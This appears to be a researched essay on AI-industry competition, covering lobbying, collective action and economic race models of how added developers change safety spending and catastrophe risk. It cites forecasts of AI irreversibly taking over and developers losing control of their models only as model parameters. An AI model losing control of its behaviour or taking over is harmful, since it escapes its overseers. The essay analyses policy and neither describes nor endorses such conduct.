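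Regulators can find a model more easily than they can judge it. Klein wrote in The New York Times that nobody understood AI systems well enough to test and audit them effectively. Officials would need the developers' help, and Microsoft offered to help governments decide which models should need a licence and what applicants should have to prove. The offer is useful, but it also gives Microsoft an obvious opportunity for regulatory capture. A regulator that can consult several large developers can at least compare their answers.

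### Relief from the race

Companies in a race may welcome a rule that slows all of them. Klein reported that many people in the industry had told him they were "desperate to be regulated", especially if it slowed them down, because competition was forcing them to go too fast and no company could slow down alone "without risking irrelevancy".

If one developer delays its next model by three months, it loses three months of sales and may lose customers permanently. If a law delays every developer by three months, each loses some sales but keeps its competitive position. A company may therefore oppose a precaution when it alone must take it but favour the same precaution as a common rule. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) describes an economic model with a similar result, in which common limits can leave all the competing companies better off. This incentive to support rules comes from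 competition rather than company size, so a developer with no rivals would not have it.

A rule provides this relief only if it binds every close competitor. An American law that left out an equally advanced Chinese developer would slow the American companies and leave them just as afraid of losing. In addition, Klein's sources were mostly engineers, who don't decide what a company tells Congress. He expected companies to resist regulation more as they became "addicted to profits."

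This motive and the wish to raise rivals' costs can lead companies to make the same speeches, but should lead them to support different rules. A company that wants to burden its rivals should favour high fixed costs and a threshold low enough to catch start-ups. One that wants to escape the race should favour limits that restrict the leaders most, and be willing to exempt companies far behind. Altman's tweet fits the second description. Microsoft's proposal to license only highly capable models also fits, but it left the threshold for later, and that threshold largely determines the effect on smaller companies.

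Supporting regulation in principle also commits a company to very little. At a closed Senate forum in September 2023, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, asked whether government needed to regulate AI, and every executive present raised a hand, according to Lazzaro. Nobody had to say which rule they wanted, who would enforce it or what it would cost. An executive can sincerely want a common rule and still oppose each bill, because one would burden the company more than its rivals and another would leave out foreign developers. Companies' responses to actual bills are better evidence of their positions.

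### Several strong developers instead of one

If one developer had a large lead, it could become dangerously powerful even without an accident. Its customers would have no comparable alternative. Officials would depend on it for their own AI systems and for advice on regulating AI. With sufficiently capable AI, the company would need fewer employees, so fewer people could refuse or report an improper order. OpenAI's founders started it partly because they feared Google would gain this kind of power.

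In this argument, a new competitor's size is an advantage. A start-up with a few hundred processors can't restrain Google, but a company as rich as Microsoft can pay for frontier training and offer customers and governments an alternative. The economist Diane Coyle made a more modest version of the argument in 2023 in *Unlocking AI's potential for everyone*. She wanted users of Microsoft's office software to be able to choose Google's language model, so that dominance in one market would not lead to dominance in the next.

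Having several developers can also help legislators. If the only developer says that a safety test is impossible, officials may have no way to check, but if another developer already runs the test, they can require it. One company may also back a law that others oppose, because it has better safeguards to sell or because its leaders are more worried. The 2023 disagreement over a new agency gave Congress two workable designs, though it also gave any senator who preferred to do nothing a reason to wait.

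More developers bring more variety of opinion only if they are independent of each other. Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer when the two called for similar licensing rules, and Google owned a stake in Anthropic, so counting each pair as two separate voices overstated that variety.

A more serious difficulty is that developers can balance one another only if they are close in ability, and a developer with close rivals can't pause alone for long without falling behind. So part of the disagreement between people who fear a single dominant company and people who fear a race is about which danger is worse. The argument that developers balance one another also partly conflicts with the argument from capture, because if large companies obtain rules that drive out their competitors, the race may slow, but power ends up in fewer hands.

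### Olson's logic of collective action

Adding developers may also make the industry worse at fighting a law. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that groups often fail to act on a shared interest because members who contribute nothing benefit as much as those who contribute. If an industry defeats a bill, for example, every company benefits, so each is tempted to leave the work to others. Small groups have less of this problem because each member's share of the benefit is larger and the others notice who hasn't contributed.

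Suppose that defeating a bill would save the industry $1.2 billion and that the campaign against it would cost $200 million. A company will pay for the whole campaign itself if it would save more than the campaign costs. With two equal companies, each would save $600 million, so either would pay alone. With twelve equal companies, each would save $100 million, so none would pay alone, and they would have to agree on how to split the cost and stop anyone from dropping out.

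Real developers differ greatly in size. If one of the twelve had a third of the market, it would save $400 million and pay for the whole campaign, and the other eleven would benefit without contributing. Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Adding small start-ups to a field that contains Google barely weakens the industry's lobbying, while dividing Google's share among several equal companies would weaken it considerably. The effect of a second giant falls between the two, because it reduces Google's share of the benefit but adds another company that might pay for the whole campaign.

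Companies can also get around the problem by forming trade associations or through investors who act for many firms at once. In the report carried by Stars and Stripes, Martin Casado of Andreessen Horowitz described most AI engineers and entrepreneurs as a "silent majority" who concentrated on their companies instead of lobbying politicians. Olson would have predicted both this and the fact that a venture capital firm, which shares in the profits of many start-ups, organised the letter to Biden. The very large companies were already well organised. A witness told Canadian legislators, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that big technology companies spent more on influence in Washington, Brussels and other capitals than almost any other sector.

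Olson's reasoning also applies to support for a law. Even if every developer would gain from a common rule, each would prefer that the others spend the money and political favours needed to pass it, so a larger field is slower to unite behind regulation. And even twelve companies are a tiny group compared with the hundreds of millions of people whom an AI accident could harm. Each of those people has a small stake in any particular bill and little reason to study it, so the companies are much better organised than the public whether there are two of them or twelve.

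## What simple race models say about adding a competitor

With or without a law, a new competitor may change how much developers spend on precautions. Anecdotes can't show by how much, so researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out what would happen under simple assumptions. Their models help to separate the effect of adding a competitor from the effect of making the existing ones richer, though they don't measure how dangerous AI is.

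The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In this model, more teams usually mean more danger, but the size of the effect depends heavily on what the teams know about each other, and under some conditions adding a team reduces the danger.

### The rules of the race

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, so taking more precautions lowers its score. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

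A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, a number from 0 to 1. At e = 0 a team is equally happy whoever wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Between companies, enmity would mostly reflect how much business a company loses when a competitor succeeds first.

The value of µ sets how much ability counts relative to cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, whatever the value of µ. When µ = 1, that point lets the weakest possible team tie with the strongest possible team, if the strongest keeps all its precautions. When µ = 10, it closes only a tenth of the gap.

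Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They consider teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

### Teams that don't know who is ahead

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all the teams are in the same position. In equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. To find s, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others stay at s.

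The team becomes slightly more likely to win. Its capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and µ, so whatever the best rival's score is, the extra points have a chance of about ε/µ of lifting the team from just below that rival to just above. The AI works with probability s whether the team wins or loses, and the team values success at 1 if it wins and at 1 − e if it doesn't. Winning instead of losing is therefore worth s − s(1 − e) = se, and the expected gain is about se × ε/µ.

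The team also loses something, because it would sometimes have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster by ε. The expected loss is ε/n. At the equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal:

se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en).

If µ/(en) is greater than 1, the teams take complete precautions and there is no danger. Otherwise, the probability of a disaster is 1 − µ/(en). With µ = 1 and e = 1, that probability is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

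The number of teams affects only a team's expected loss from taking shortcuts. A shortcut raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether it has one rival or eleven, but the team's carelessness hurts it only if it wins. A team that expects to win one race in five has less to fear from its shortcuts than a team that expects to win one in two, so it takes more of them.

The first few rivals add most of the risk. With the same values of µ and e, a third team raises the probability of a disaster from 50% to 67% and a fourth raises it to 75%, while a twelfth raises it only from 90.9% to 91.7%. Microsoft's entry would therefore add far more risk if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were the only real contenders than if a dozen companies were already competing.

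Adding a team can also make no difference. When µ = 3 and e = 1, up to three teams take complete precautions. A fourth brings a 25% chance of disaster, which rises to 50% with six teams. Lower enmity allows more teams to race safely. With µ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams are perfectly safe, but five face a 60% chance of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI teams were nearly ignorant of their own capability, because they knew what staff and money they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would solve it. This is less true of companies that now compare their models with their rivals' every few weeks.

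### Teams that know everyone's capability

When every team knows every capability, the race depends on the gap Δ between the best team and the runner-up. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win. Cutting safety is therefore not worthwhile as long as s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that doesn't tempt the runner-up, which is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is larger than e.

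If n teams have random capabilities, the average gap between the best two is µ/(n + 1), which shrinks as teams are added. When µ is at most e, the probability of a disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). With µ = 1 and e = 1, this is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

This version also shows why a newcomer's capability matters. Suppose that e = 0.5, the leader's capability is 1.0 and the runner-up's is 0.7. The gap of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster. A newcomer with a capability of 0.5 changes nothing, because the gap between the leader and the runner-up is still 0.3. A newcomer at 0.9 cuts the gap to 0.1 and raises the chance of disaster to 80%. But a newcomer at 1.4 takes the lead by 0.4, which lowers the chance of disaster to 20%.

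In this model, a newcomer can make the race safer if it is strong enough to leave everyone else behind, but it makes the race much more dangerous if it almost catches the leader. A weak start-up has no effect. Microsoft's own models in 2026 approached those of the leaders without passing them, so the model implies that Microsoft would make the race much more dangerous if it got closer still.

### When five teams are safer than two

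The result can reverse when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Capable teams then expect to win even if they are careful, while weak teams take risks. In equilibrium, a team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/(e(n − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

With e = 0.5, a team with capability x takes precautions of x/1.5 when there are two teams and x/3 when there are five. A team with a capability of 1.5 therefore takes complete precautions when it has one rival but only half when it has four. Additional rivals make any given team less careful, but they also make a weak winner less likely, since a weak team can win only if all the others are weak too.

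When µ is large enough, the second effect is stronger. The probability of a disaster is 0.75/µ² for two teams (if µ is at least 1.5) and 40.5/µ⁵ for five teams (if µ is at least 3). These probabilities are equal when µ³ = 54, or µ ≈ 3.8, and above that value five teams are safer than two.

The case of µ = 5 shows how this happens. Two teams take risks only if both have capabilities below 1.5, which has a probability of 9%. The better team then has, on average, a one-in-three chance of causing a disaster, so the overall risk is 3%. With five teams, all five must be below 3, which has a probability of about 8%. But the best of the five is then usually close to 3 and so fairly careful. Its average chance of causing a disaster is one in six, so the overall risk is about 1.3%.

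| What each team knows | 2 teams (µ = 1, e = 1) | 5 teams (µ = 1, e = 1) | 2 teams (µ = 4, e = 0.5) | 5 teams (µ = 4, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

The reversal offers little reassurance about a dangerous race, because five teams are safer than two only when the race is fairly safe for other reasons. At µ ≈ 3.8, the probability of disaster is already down to about 5%. With e = 1, µ must exceed about 7.3 before five teams are safer, and the probability there is about 2.5%. A single extra team can help somewhat sooner. With e = 0.5, three teams are safer than two once µ exceeds about 2.7, where the probability is close to 11%.

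The reversal also depends on secrecy. In the table's mild race, with µ = 4 and e = 0.5, five teams are slightly safer than two if each team knows only its own capability, but more than twice as dangerous if every team knows the others' capabilities too. Frontier developers fall between these two cases. Anyone can test their released models, and several companies publish rankings, but a developer may keep its best model private for months.

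### Whether information adds danger

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger is lowest when the teams know nothing, even about themselves. They suggested that teams should sometimes keep their capabilities secret, but warned that secrecy makes it harder to build trust. If the finding held generally, it would count against requiring companies to report what their models can do.

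The model's formulas include a case in which openness lowers the risk. For two teams with µ = 1 and e = 0.5, the probability of a disaster is about 56% when each knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both teams' capabilities. Openness helps because it sometimes shows the leader that it is far enough ahead to race less hard.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, developed this point. They study two countries racing to build a dangerous military technology, and they change one of Armstrong's assumptions. In his model, the team with the highest score always wins. In theirs, research involves luck, so a better score only improves a country's chances. The chance that country 1 wins is

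e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where k₁ and k₂ are the countries' scores, m is the race's decisiveness, and the e in this formula is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. A lead of half a point gives a 62% chance of winning when m = 1 and a 95% chance when m = 6. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong's.

Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because a small shortcut then improves a country's chances more. Decisiveness also determines how information about capabilities affects safety. Countries that discover a wide gap between them compete less, while countries that discover they are nearly level may cut their precautions drastically. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is very decisive. In the example they plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is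 safer until decisiveness (m) reaches 6. Not knowing one's own capability is at least as safe as private knowledge at every level of decisiveness, but a company that tests its models can hardly choose not to know.

They illustrate the argument with the Cold War. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". American officials couldn't check, thought they were far behind and built missiles quickly. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, while the United States had 40. Better information might have calmed that race. The launch of the Sputnik satellite, also in October 1957, had the opposite effect, because this public proof of a rival's success pushed the United States to speed up a satellite programme that it had not treated as urgent. These cases make the mechanism easier to picture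 but are weak evidence for it, because the researchers chose them to fit, and the missile race was dangerous more because of the missiles themselves than because of careless engineering.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. This is important for AI because a company that is about to lose the race can still cause an accident with its model. If the winner's and loser's precautions count equally, each side bears only part of the consequences of its carelessness and relies on the other to be careful. This raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75% in the version of Armstrong's race where nobody knows any capability, with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1.

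In all of these models, competitors choose their precautions once and can't respond to what a rival does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can. Each advances until it decides to stop for good, and the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits depends on how far the more advanced one has gone. If each company immediately sees when the other stops, neither will go past a certain limit. A company that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival no longer has anyone to outrun.

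If the news travels slowly enough, there are also equilibria in which neither company ever stops and a disaster is certain. The argument for a limit also works with more than two companies, provided that each can see the others stop, so in this model adding a rival that everyone can observe need not prevent restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, reaches a related result for companies that can slow down and speed up again. If they hide new capabilities until release, a company can build a longer lead before its rival responds, which makes mutual slowing harder to sustain.

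More openness doesn't always help, though. Fudenberg and Koh find that when companies are only moderately confident that their rivals are rational, somewhat faster detection can tempt each of them to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping early becomes a stable outcome again only when detection is faster still.

### A model that includes the developers' resources

In Armstrong's model, teams differ in ability but have no budgets, so it can't show what happens when a rich company enters or an existing developer finds a rich backer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more resources into speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety reduces the probability that AGI ends in a catastrophe, which the paper calls "doom",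 but delays AGI.

In the model's first case, more companies divide a fixed pool of resources, and a larger share of the pool goes into speed. AGI arrives sooner, with a higher probability of doom when it does. To take an invented example, suppose the whole industry has 100 units of computing power. Two companies with 50 units each might put half into speed, leaving each with 25 for safety. Five companies with 20 units each might put 70% into speed, leaving each with 6. The winner is then much less careful, both because the companies are smaller and because competition has pushed them to spend a larger share on speed.

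Their second result is that when the number of companies exceeds a critical level, a company that reaches AGI can expect to lose from it, yet the companies race anyway. Below that level, the company can expect to gain, even allowing for the chance of doom. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy at the University of Chicago, where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had taken part, so it might as well take part and hope to win.

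Joining a race to build AGI can be rational for a company even if every company would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose that the builder gains 100 if AGI goes well, every company loses 100 if it goes badly, and the chance of it going badly is 60%. The builder's expected gain is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so every company would prefer that nobody built it. But if four others are going to build it anyway, a company that stays out expects to lose 60. If it joins and has a one-in-five chance of winning, it adds an expected gain of 0.2 × 0.4 × 100 = 8, so it expects to lose 52. Joining is therefore the better choice as long as it doesn't make the bad outcome much more likely.

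*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds the same pattern by treating AGI as an investment that a company can make now or later. It uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which companies rush ahead at an expected loss. It proposes legal liability as a remedy, even though no company could pay for the worst accidents. The paper argues that smaller and existential accidents come from the same underlying failure, so a company that holds back an untested system for fear of paying for smaller accidents reduces the risk of both.

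These conclusions depend on a large reward for being first. Without one, competition can slow companies down. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can lead companies to release AI too early, especially when their technologies are similar. But companies may also delay release to learn from a rival's mistakes.

### What happens when developers become richer

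The third result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is the most relevant to Microsoft and Google. When every company has more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the effect on the probability of doom depends on the same critical number of companies. Extra resources make doom more likely above that number, but can make it less likely below it, because companies can spend more on safety as well as on speed.

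Greater size can therefore make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on the number of competitors. In this model, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in early 2023 brought AGI closer. It might still have made AGI's arrival less dangerous if there were few competitors, but it would have made it more dangerous if there were many. Someone who worries mainly that lawmakers need time would have reason to dislike the investment in both cases, because AGI would arrive sooner.

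Microsoft's decision to train its own frontier models differs because it adds a company and brings new money. The result about a fixed pool doesn't directly apply, since Microsoft did not take its processors from a common stock, although chips are scarce enough that its purchases probably leave fewer for others. The additional competitor still pushes the others to move faster. It could also raise the number of companies above the critical number, and then every later investment by any of them would increase the danger.

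Nobody knows whether the real industry is above or below that number. The answer depends on how much companies expect to gain from being first, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and how much safety work reduces the risk. Companies disagree about all three. The model shows the direction of each effect, while *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* tries to calculate how large the pressure to race is.

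### Policies that follow from the model

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, limits on computing power delay AGI, but with few companies they may also reduce safety spending and make AGI more dangerous when it comes. Dziuda told the Harris School that the answer could be to limit the number of competitors and support those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. This would suit large incumbents, so officials should expect them to ask for it whether or not the number of competitors is below the critical number.

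Armstrong and colleagues likewise recommended encouraging groups to merge. In their model, a merger helps only by removing a competitor. In the Chicago model, it also creates a company with more resources, which can increase or reduce the benefit depending on how many other companies remain.

Commitments are a less drastic policy. If one company convinces its rivals that it will move more slowly and spend more on safety, they feel less pressure and slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. But rivals respond only to commitments they believe, and a company that can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026, will find it hard to make a believable one.

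A government could also enter the race with a public project that puts safety before speed. The researchers find that such a project could provide a safer route to AGI and lead private companies to be more cautious, and the Harris School reports that Switzerland is pursuing something similar. Although the project would add a competitor with a large budget, it could still lower the risk because its aims are different. Armstrong's model can't represent such a newcomer because it gives all teams the same attitude to disaster and to one another. For the same reason, it can't be used to test Habryka's complaint that Microsoft and Google cared less about safety than the laboratories already in the lead.

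## The assumptions on which the models disagree

Economists who model competition between AI companies reach opposite conclusions about safety, largely because they make different assumptions about the reward for speed and who bears the losses from an accident. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan calculates that each additional developer increases the pressure to race. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds that companies competing for customers spend more on safety than would maximise their joint profit.

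### The price of a month's delay

Gan models the period from when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and keeps that share constant. Another 5% goes to safety research, and customers get the rest. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of every developer.

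Delay can reduce the danger because safety research continues in the meantime. Gan assumes that a year of this research cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds. But delay also adds danger, because the world is exposed to existing models for longer. If safety research made no progress, slowing down would only add exposure, and in Gan's calculations developers would then race even under a common rule.

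The danger takes the form of a hazard, a rate that adds up over time. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), where e is 2.718, so a total of 1.39 means a probability of 75%. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the hazard avoided exceeds a hurdle:

Nr + k(N − 1)P/(P + NB).

N is the number of developers. The discount rate, r, measures their impatience, and Gan sets it at 0.25% a month. P, the prize for commercial leadership, is three times B, which is what each developer is worth without it. The parameter k measures the advantage of arriving early. At Gan's value of 0.075, a year's lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55% of the time instead of a third of the time.

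With three developers, the first term is 3 × 0.25% = 0.75% and the second is 7.5% × 2 × 3/(3 + 3) = 7.5%, so the hurdle is about 8.3% a month. The hurdle is 0.5% + 4.5% = 5.0% with two developers and 1.0% + 9.6% = 10.6% with four.

With three developers, arriving a month earlier is worth about 2.75% of a developer's stake, 0.25% from a shorter wait and 2.5% from better odds of winning the prize. But the developer bears only a third of the loss its speed causes the industry. A month's delay therefore benefits the developer only if the hazard it avoids is at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.25%.

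Under a common rule, the hurdle is only r, or 0.25%, however many developers there are. All developers arrive together, so none improves its odds, and the industry counts the whole loss. In the scenario, each extra month of delay avoids more hazard when developers are moving fast than when they are moving slowly, so they speed up until the hazard avoided by another month of delay rises to the hurdle.

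| Developers | Hurdle (per month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Five, racing | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

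The fifth developer changes nothing because four have already reached the limit, spending 95% of their computing power on capability research and 5% on safety, with none left for customers. Real companies couldn't do this for long because customers pay for the processors. Gan leaves that revenue out, so the 95% is best read as a sign of strong pressure to race. The common rule is also extreme, because it almost stops capability research for years. If a rule could delay arrival by at most twelve months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

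### Illustrative inputs

These numbers describe a scenario and are not forecasts. Gan took four of the inputs from *How to pace the US frontier* by AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, which proposes ways for the US government to slow development. The group gave the figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of making AI safe. Its example has three companies, a period of a year and a half at full speed, and a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over, which falls to about 40% if regulators cap each company's estimated risk.

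Gan then chose k so that three developers would put half their computing power into research. The 50% and 75% for three developers are therefore assumptions, and the model only estimates what happens when the number of developers changes. Those estimates are sensitive to k. If an early arrival matters half as much, three developers put 8% into research and face a 49% chance of catastrophe, which is slightly safer than two developers in the original scenario. If it matters twice as much, three developers behave like four. Any argument about the number of developers that uses these results therefore also depends on how much a lead is worth.

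Gan also reports a milder case, in which racing at full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe. A common rule reduces that chance to 3.8%, a drop of 21 percentage points compared with 69 in the main scenario. The hurdle for three developers falls to 1.7% a month. The formula gives roughly 1.1% for two developers and 2.3% for four, so a new developer still adds pressure. In this case k is about 0.01, so a year's lead improves a developer's odds by about 12%. Developers have less reason to hold back when the danger is milder, so a much weaker contest is enough to explain the same fast race.

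The main source of the pressure also changes. In the main scenario it is the contest for the prize, without which three developers would put only 0.33% of their computing power into research, with a 12% chance of catastrophe. In the milder case, the hazard externality (the part of the danger that falls on other developers) explains slightly more of the gap between racing and a common rule than the contest does, averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be removed. The order matters because the causes multiply each other. A developer that bears a third of the loss treats every gain from speed, including better odds of the prize, as if it were three times as large.

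Surveys of AI researchers give even lower probabilities, with medians of 5% to 10%, although they don't assume a race at full speed. If the probability is below about 12%, Gan's model can't reproduce the assumed race, because impatience and the hazard externality alone would push developers past 50%.

### Danger that grows with the number of developers

The main scenario assumes that four developers pose the same total risk as two moving at the same speed, because each contributes a smaller share. This assumption may be reasonable for risks that depend on how fast the whole industry moves. It fits accidents at individual companies less well, because each additional developer could lose control of its own models, and its staff could make mistakes.

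Gan therefore works out a second version in which each developer carries a fixed danger, equal to a third of the original total. The hurdle is about 7.5% a month for two developers, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. It peaks at three because a developer no longer counts a smaller share of its own danger as others join, while the prize becomes a smaller part of what the industry is worth. A fourth developer would thus make each of the others slightly more careful.

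In Gan's calculations, the total risk still rises with each added developer, up to five. If four developers each kept half their computing power in research, they would create a third more hazard than three, and the chance of catastrophe would be 84%. Because they slow down a little, the chance is somewhat lower, but still above 75%. So even if existing developers were as careful after Microsoft or another company arrived as they were before, the newcomer could still have added danger.

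### Restraint, safety spending and publication

If one of the three developers slows to the pace of the common rule while the other two choose their own pace, those two cut their research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This reduction is 27% of what the common rule would achieve. Milder limits, at 5% or 10% of computing power, also achieve less than a third as much when only one developer follows them as when they bind everyone.

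Most of the gain comes from the assumption that each developer accounts for a third of the danger. Even if the other two had not slowed at all, the chance would have fallen to about 61%. If the danger depended only on the most capable model, as in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, one developer's pause would not directly reduce it while a rival stayed at the frontier.

When one developer slows down, whether its rivals do too depends on the number of developers. The slowdown improves the rivals' odds of winning the prize, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe. But with three or more developers, extra speed also improves their odds by more than before. Gan finds that rivals follow a small slowdown only if the prize P is more than N(N − 2) times B, where N is the number of developers. Any prize is enough with two developers, but with four it must exceed eight times B, so at the assumed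 three times B the others would speed up instead. Rivals are therefore more likely to follow a careful developer's slowdown when there are few developers.

Requiring safety work alone also achieves less than expected, because developers move faster when the danger is lower. If every developer had to put 25% of its computing power into safety, capability research would rise from 50% to 75%, at the expense of customers, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. If a common rule also limited speed, the chance would be 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before, because it relies on voluntary audits and doesn't limit speed.

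Full and immediate publication would work much better in the model. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all would share one frontier and none could get ahead. Each developer's research would also bring arrival forward for everyone and endanger everyone in the same proportion. The hurdle would fall to 0.25%, the same as under a common rule, regardless of the number of developers.

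Real publication falls short of this, because a developer that releases its findings after a few months keeps a lead for those months, and one that holds some research back can still use it to race. Foreign rivals would read the findings too. Gan's model also counts only catastrophes in which a developer loses control of its own AI, so it leaves out people who might use published methods to do harm on purpose. AI Futures Project suggests a narrower use of the same incentive. Companies would have to devote a minimum share of their computing power, perhaps 25%, to safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this computing power to improve its models would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

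### Developers that can respond to each other

In Gan's model, developers choose a pace once and keep it. At the pace set by a common rule, each developer would gain by speeding up, so a voluntary promise to go slowly would fail. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies can change speed at any moment and can see what the other is doing. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and a disaster that ends both companies' profits becomes possible only when the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge.

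When the danger is low, both companies race. When it is moderate, they may either race or develop only as fast as safety work allows, depending on what each expects of the other. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the companies hold back even without regulation. This is because a company whose rival pauses has little to gain from risking a disaster that would ruin both.

The researcher David Tan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his model of two rivals racing to deploy AGI, a catastrophe harms both companies whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when a company compares going first with letting its rival go first. A worse catastrophe deters neither company, and it widens the "suicide region" in which both go ahead at an expected loss.

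The models differ in whether a company expects its rival to copy its restraint. If it does, the company can prevent the disaster by waiting, but if it expects the rival to deploy anyway, waiting saves nobody. This assumption also affects what a law must do. In Gan's model, the law has to punish developers that break the limit. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, when the danger is high, the law might only need to let each company see that the other has slowed down.

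### Companies that compete for customers

Tsoy, of the research institute INSAIT in Sofia, studies companies that build products on another company's model. One example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots use the same provider's model. A chatbot might give a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, which would hurt the agency's reputation. The provider can train the model to make fewer such errors, and each agency can train its own version further.

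Accidents add to a developer's costs, so a developer that prevents them can undercut its rivals and take some of their sales. Developers as a group don't gain when sales move from one to another, so competition leads them to invest more in safety than they would if they maximised their joint profit.

But more competitors lead each agency to invest less, even though its investment rises relative to what would suit the industry. Suppose the agencies' services are half interchangeable, or 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1. By Tsoy's formulas, when there are two agencies, each gains 1.33 times as much from cutting its accident costs as the industry does. When there are five, each gains 2.33 times as much as the industry. Yet the gain to each agency is about a third smaller with five than with two, because each has fewer sales over which to spread the cost of safety training.

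The provider has different incentives because its safety training helps every agency at once. It invests more as the number of agencies grows, and with enough of them it may invest so much that the agencies add nothing themselves. It still tends to invest less than would be best for the industry, because it must bargain over fees and receives only part of the benefit.

Frontier developers correspond to the provider in this model, so the argument about Microsoft and Google concerns the number of providers. Tsoy sketches a version with several providers. If customers find it hard to switch, competition lowers providers' fees but doesn't change how much they invest in safety, because that depends on how much accidents cost. His result about competition therefore supports having several companies that sell AI products, but gives little reason to expect that adding frontier developers would improve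 safety.

Tsoy also excludes catastrophes and considers only everyday errors that extra training data can reduce, such as bad advice that a travel agency can correct. He assumes that the additional safety training doesn't make a model less useful and that no agency gains enough from AI to drive the others out of the market.

### Conditions that decide the direction

The effect of another developer depends first on whether arriving early wins a lasting prize, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume. The prize is smaller for today's products, since many customers can switch when a better model appears. It would grow if the leader's AI did most of the building of its successor, because an early lead could then become permanent. Competition among the same developers could therefore become dangerous even if it is fairly harmless now.

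Customers can reward care only if they notice its absence. They will notice when a chatbot invents a refund policy, and business customers may test for it before they buy. They can't easily see whether a developer protects its models from theft or watches the AI agents that work inside the company. Some of the worst dangers may arise before a model is on sale, when it has no customers to lose. Competition for customers should therefore improve visible kinds of safety more than hidden ones, and could even draw staff and computing power away from the hidden ones.

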